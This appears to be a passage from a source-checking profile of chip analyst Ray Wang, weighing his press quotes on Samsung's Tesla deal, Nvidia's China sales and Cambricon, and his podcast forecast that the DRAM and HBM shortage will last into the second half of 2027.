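| July 31, 2025 | CNN | Samsung's results and its Tesla contract | Quoted, as Futurum Group |
| August 6, 2025 | South China Morning Post | OpenAI's open models | Listed on his topic page |
| August 26, 2025 | South China Morning Post | Profile of the chip designer Cambricon | Listed on his topic page |
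| September 4, 2025 | South China Morning Post | Fall in Cambricon's shares | Listed on his topic page |
| January 14, 2026 | South China Morning Post | Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Listed on his topic page |
| February 16, 2026 | Bloomberg's Odd Lots | Memory shortage | Interviewed, as SemiAnalysis |
| July 2026 | CNBC | CXMT | Interviewed, as SemiAnalysis |

Only the CNN story and the podcast give his views directly. He called CXMT "already a very serious player" in a CNBC interview, but the source for this is Webull's story, and no CNBC page for the interview has been found.

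### Nvidia's China sales and Cambricon

The South China Morning Post's topic page prints the opening lines of each article, and none of them mention Wang. The page shows that the paper associates him with these stories. He probably gave its reporters a comment for each, but the page doesn't include his views.

At the time of the July 2025 article, Nvidia was preparing to resume sales of the H20, and Chinese state media were warning of a glut, with only about 30% of the country's AI computing capacity in use. Three months earlier, Wang had described strong Chinese demand for the H20. Strong demand and idle capacity are compatible if the idle data centres held older or unsuitable chips, but without his actual remark, a reader can't tell whether he thought so.

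The January 2026 article covers a later change in the same policy. President Trump had approved sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia accelerator. Many Chinese commentators suspected the approval was a trap to keep China dependent on American technology, and critics in the United States objected to it on security grounds.

Two of the other articles are about Cambricon, a Shanghai-listed company whose shares had risen about tenfold in two years. In late August 2025 they traded at more than 4,000 times its annual earnings, compared with less than 60 for Nvidia. On September 4 they fell 14.4%. Comments on such a volatile share go out of date quickly, so any quotation from Wang on Cambricon should include its exact date.

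The article about OpenAI's models needs the most careful checking, because it falls outside his usual subjects and R "Ray" Wang of Constellation Research could easily have commented on it. If the paper assigns articles to topic pages by name, it could have put an article quoting the other man on his page. The affiliation printed in the article would show which of them it quotes.

### Samsung's contract with Tesla

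CNN quoted Wang in a story on Samsung's second-quarter results. The date comes from Shaik (2025), who reported the same results on July 31, 2025, in *Samsung's smartphone business shines amid company's chip struggles*. Samsung had just agreed to make chips for Tesla in a $16.5 billion deal.

Liu quoted only one word from Wang directly, "significant". He is otherwise paraphrased as saying that the contract could help Samsung's weak profits, prove that it can make advanced chips and fill more of its Texas plant, which would improve the return on that investment.

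Wang's list of benefits is reasonable, but any help to Samsung's profits was some way off. Samsung had postponed the plant's opening from 2024 to 2026 because it struggled to find customers. Sanjeev Rana, head of Korea research at the brokerage CLSA, said in the same story that mass production for Tesla wouldn't start until 2027. His firm estimated that Samsung's contract chipmaking business had lost 5.6 trillion won ($4.1 billion) in 2024 and would lose more in 2025. The story doesn't say how much Wang expected profits to rise, or when.

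The quotation is good evidence of his opinion on that day. It also shows that a CNN reporter treated him as an authority on Samsung's contract chipmaking, rather than its memory business, about six weeks after Futurum announced his appointment. But like most press quotations, it cannot be checked as a forecast, because it contains no figure or date and CNN had no room for his reasoning.

### The Odd Lots interview

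Wang appeared on the Odd Lots podcast for about 45 minutes. The podcast's page describes him as "an analyst at SemiAnalysis" and a co-author of the February 2026 article on the memory shortage. StationLM's transcript, *Ray Wang on How AI Is Causing DRAM Prices to Surge* (2026), dates the episode to February 16, ten days after the article. The hosts, Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway, said he was speaking from Korea.

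The machine-generated transcript misspells Wang's name as "Ray Wong", his handle as "rwong07" and CXMT as "CSMT", so a search for the correct names can miss it. At one point he seems to say the Chinese memory makers are three years behind the Korean ones, then four, and it is unclear from the text whether he was correcting himself or talking about two products. His general argument is easy to follow, but exact wording should be checked against the audio.

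Wang traced the shortage to the slump before it. Device makers bought a lot of DRAM during the pandemic and then stopped, so memory companies cut their investment. Little new capacity was ready in 2024 and 2025, when demand from AI rose sharply.

HBM made the shortage worse. Wang said a wafer yields about three times as many bits when used for ordinary DRAM as for HBM. At that ratio, a factory that makes 300 units of ordinary DRAM from 100 wafers would make 270 units of it and ten of HBM if it moved ten wafers to HBM. Phone and PC makers would have 10% less to buy, and total output would fall by almost 7%. Wang expected the ratio to widen with HBM4 and the generation after it.

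By February, prices had risen so far that ordinary DRAM earned higher margins than HBM, but Wang thought manufacturers would keep investing heavily in HBM because it was their main source of growth and a supplier that fell behind in it would find it hard to recover. Ordinary DRAM follows a common standard, so suppliers compete mostly on price, whereas a company that stacks HBM well can stand out. His forecast depends a good deal on this judgement about how managers will behave, since moving many wafers back to ordinary DRAM would ease the shortage for phones and PCs.

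The immediate limit in 2026 was a shortage of clean rooms, the dust-free halls for chipmaking equipment, so none of the three leading makers could simply install more machines. They could move existing lines to newer production processes that fit more bits on each wafer, but that takes time. SK Hynix was also already using one of those processes for HBM, so ordinary DRAM wouldn't get all of the gain.

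On the demand side, Wang said that AI needs memory at nearly every stage. A model generates its answer piece by piece and has to keep the earlier material in memory, so long documents and long answers take more memory than short ones. AI agents add to demand because they also run on ordinary servers, which hold a lot of DRAM.

He also thought some customers were buying ahead of need, and pointed to inventories at the big suppliers, which had fallen every quarter since, he believed, the third quarter of 2025. Figures from the research firm TrendForce, reported in Cyprus Mail's *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025), confirm the fall but show that most of it came earlier. Suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of DRAM in late 2024, three to eight weeks in July 2025 and two to four in October.

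He said price had become less important to console and phone makers than getting any memory at all. Buyers wanted agreements of a year or more, but suppliers preferred to renegotiate each quarter while prices were rising. Suppliers, he said, would serve their biggest customers first and put HBM and server memory ahead of memory for phones and PCs.

### How long he expected the shortage to last

Wang said the cycle would "safely" last until the second half of 2027. StationLM's summary above the transcript shortens this to "until mid-2027", which turns a cautious minimum into an earlier end date. He also said memory would still be short in 2027, and that his model showed the shortage getting worse that year, partly because Nvidia's coming servers would hold about three times as much memory. He was less sure of this. Improved production processes and new wafer capacity were both due to add supply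 in 2027, and he called the end of the cycle tricky to estimate. Plants announced in 2026 would probably not matter much until 2028.

He described the result as a four-year cycle and compared it with earlier ones that took 15 to 18 months to peak. The comparison exaggerates the current boom's length because he counted from the second half of 2023, when demand for Nvidia's chips took off. Earlier in the interview, he had called 2023 and 2024 a down cycle for memory. He said prices began to respond around the second quarter of 2025. From then to the second half of 2027 is a little over two years, which is still long by the industry's standards but much less exceptional.

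So far the forecast has held up. In July 2026 Mark Newman, a memory analyst at Bernstein, said in Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) that demand far exceeded supply and the gap was still widening. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, described DRAM as tight in November and the outlook as gloomy. A week later Sean (2026), in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*, reported that Intel's Lip-Bu Tan had said prices were up six- or sevenfold and buyers might still not get supply. Tan's remark is very close to Wang's earlier point that price comes second.

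Wang's date is more likely to be too early than too late. Micron's first new plant in Idaho won't start processing wafers until around the middle of 2027, and it will then need time to reach full output. MS Hwang of the research firm Counterpoint told Benzinga (2026) that the industry's expansion plans wouldn't all be contributing to production until 2028 at the earliest. This agrees with what Wang said about newly announced plants, though the two forecasts seem to differ if a headline gives only his "second half of 2027".

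Acer's chairman disagrees with all of them. Duprey (2026) reports in *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing Bubble* that he accused the big suppliers of using public forecasts of a shortage as a covert signal to keep prices high, and that he expects China to end the boom. He isn't neutral, since Acer makes PCs and would gain from cheaper memory. Suppliers do profit when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, but his accusation doesn't explain the thin inventories of late 2025, which would be hard to produce through forecasts alone.

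Wang's argument is most open to change on China. He told Odd Lots that CXMT earned 90% to 95% of its revenue in mainland China and Hong Kong, and that China accounted for about a quarter of world DRAM demand. He therefore saw competition with Chinese suppliers as mostly confined to China. By July, according to Axios, the Financial Times and Bloomberg had reported that Apple was discussing purchases from Chinese memory makers. An Apple order could give those companies a large customer from outside China and weaken the separation he drew between the Chinese market and the rest of the world.

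Wang also cited Apple's guidance that memory costs would meaningfully hurt its margins only in the second half of 2026. By early July, Apple had announced price increases and named memory as a main reason. The timing fits the forecast, which was Apple's rather than his own.

### Old job titles in the press

The South China Morning Post's topic page still described Wang as a research director at Futurum in April 2026, at least two months after he had moved to SemiAnalysis. Newspapers have little reason to update these short descriptions, so the page is poor evidence of where he worked that spring.

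The page also doesn't show that he writes for the paper. The paper's reporters wrote all five articles, and the paper files them under his name as a subject. One of the reporters is named Orange Wang, so someone skimming the bylines could confuse the two.

The January 2026 article could still help date his move from Futurum to SemiAnalysis, because it appeared between his last listed Futurum piece and his first known SemiAnalysis byline. If the reporters identify him as a SemiAnalysis analyst, he had moved by January 14. If they identify him as a Futurum analyst, he may already have moved, since they could have used an old title.
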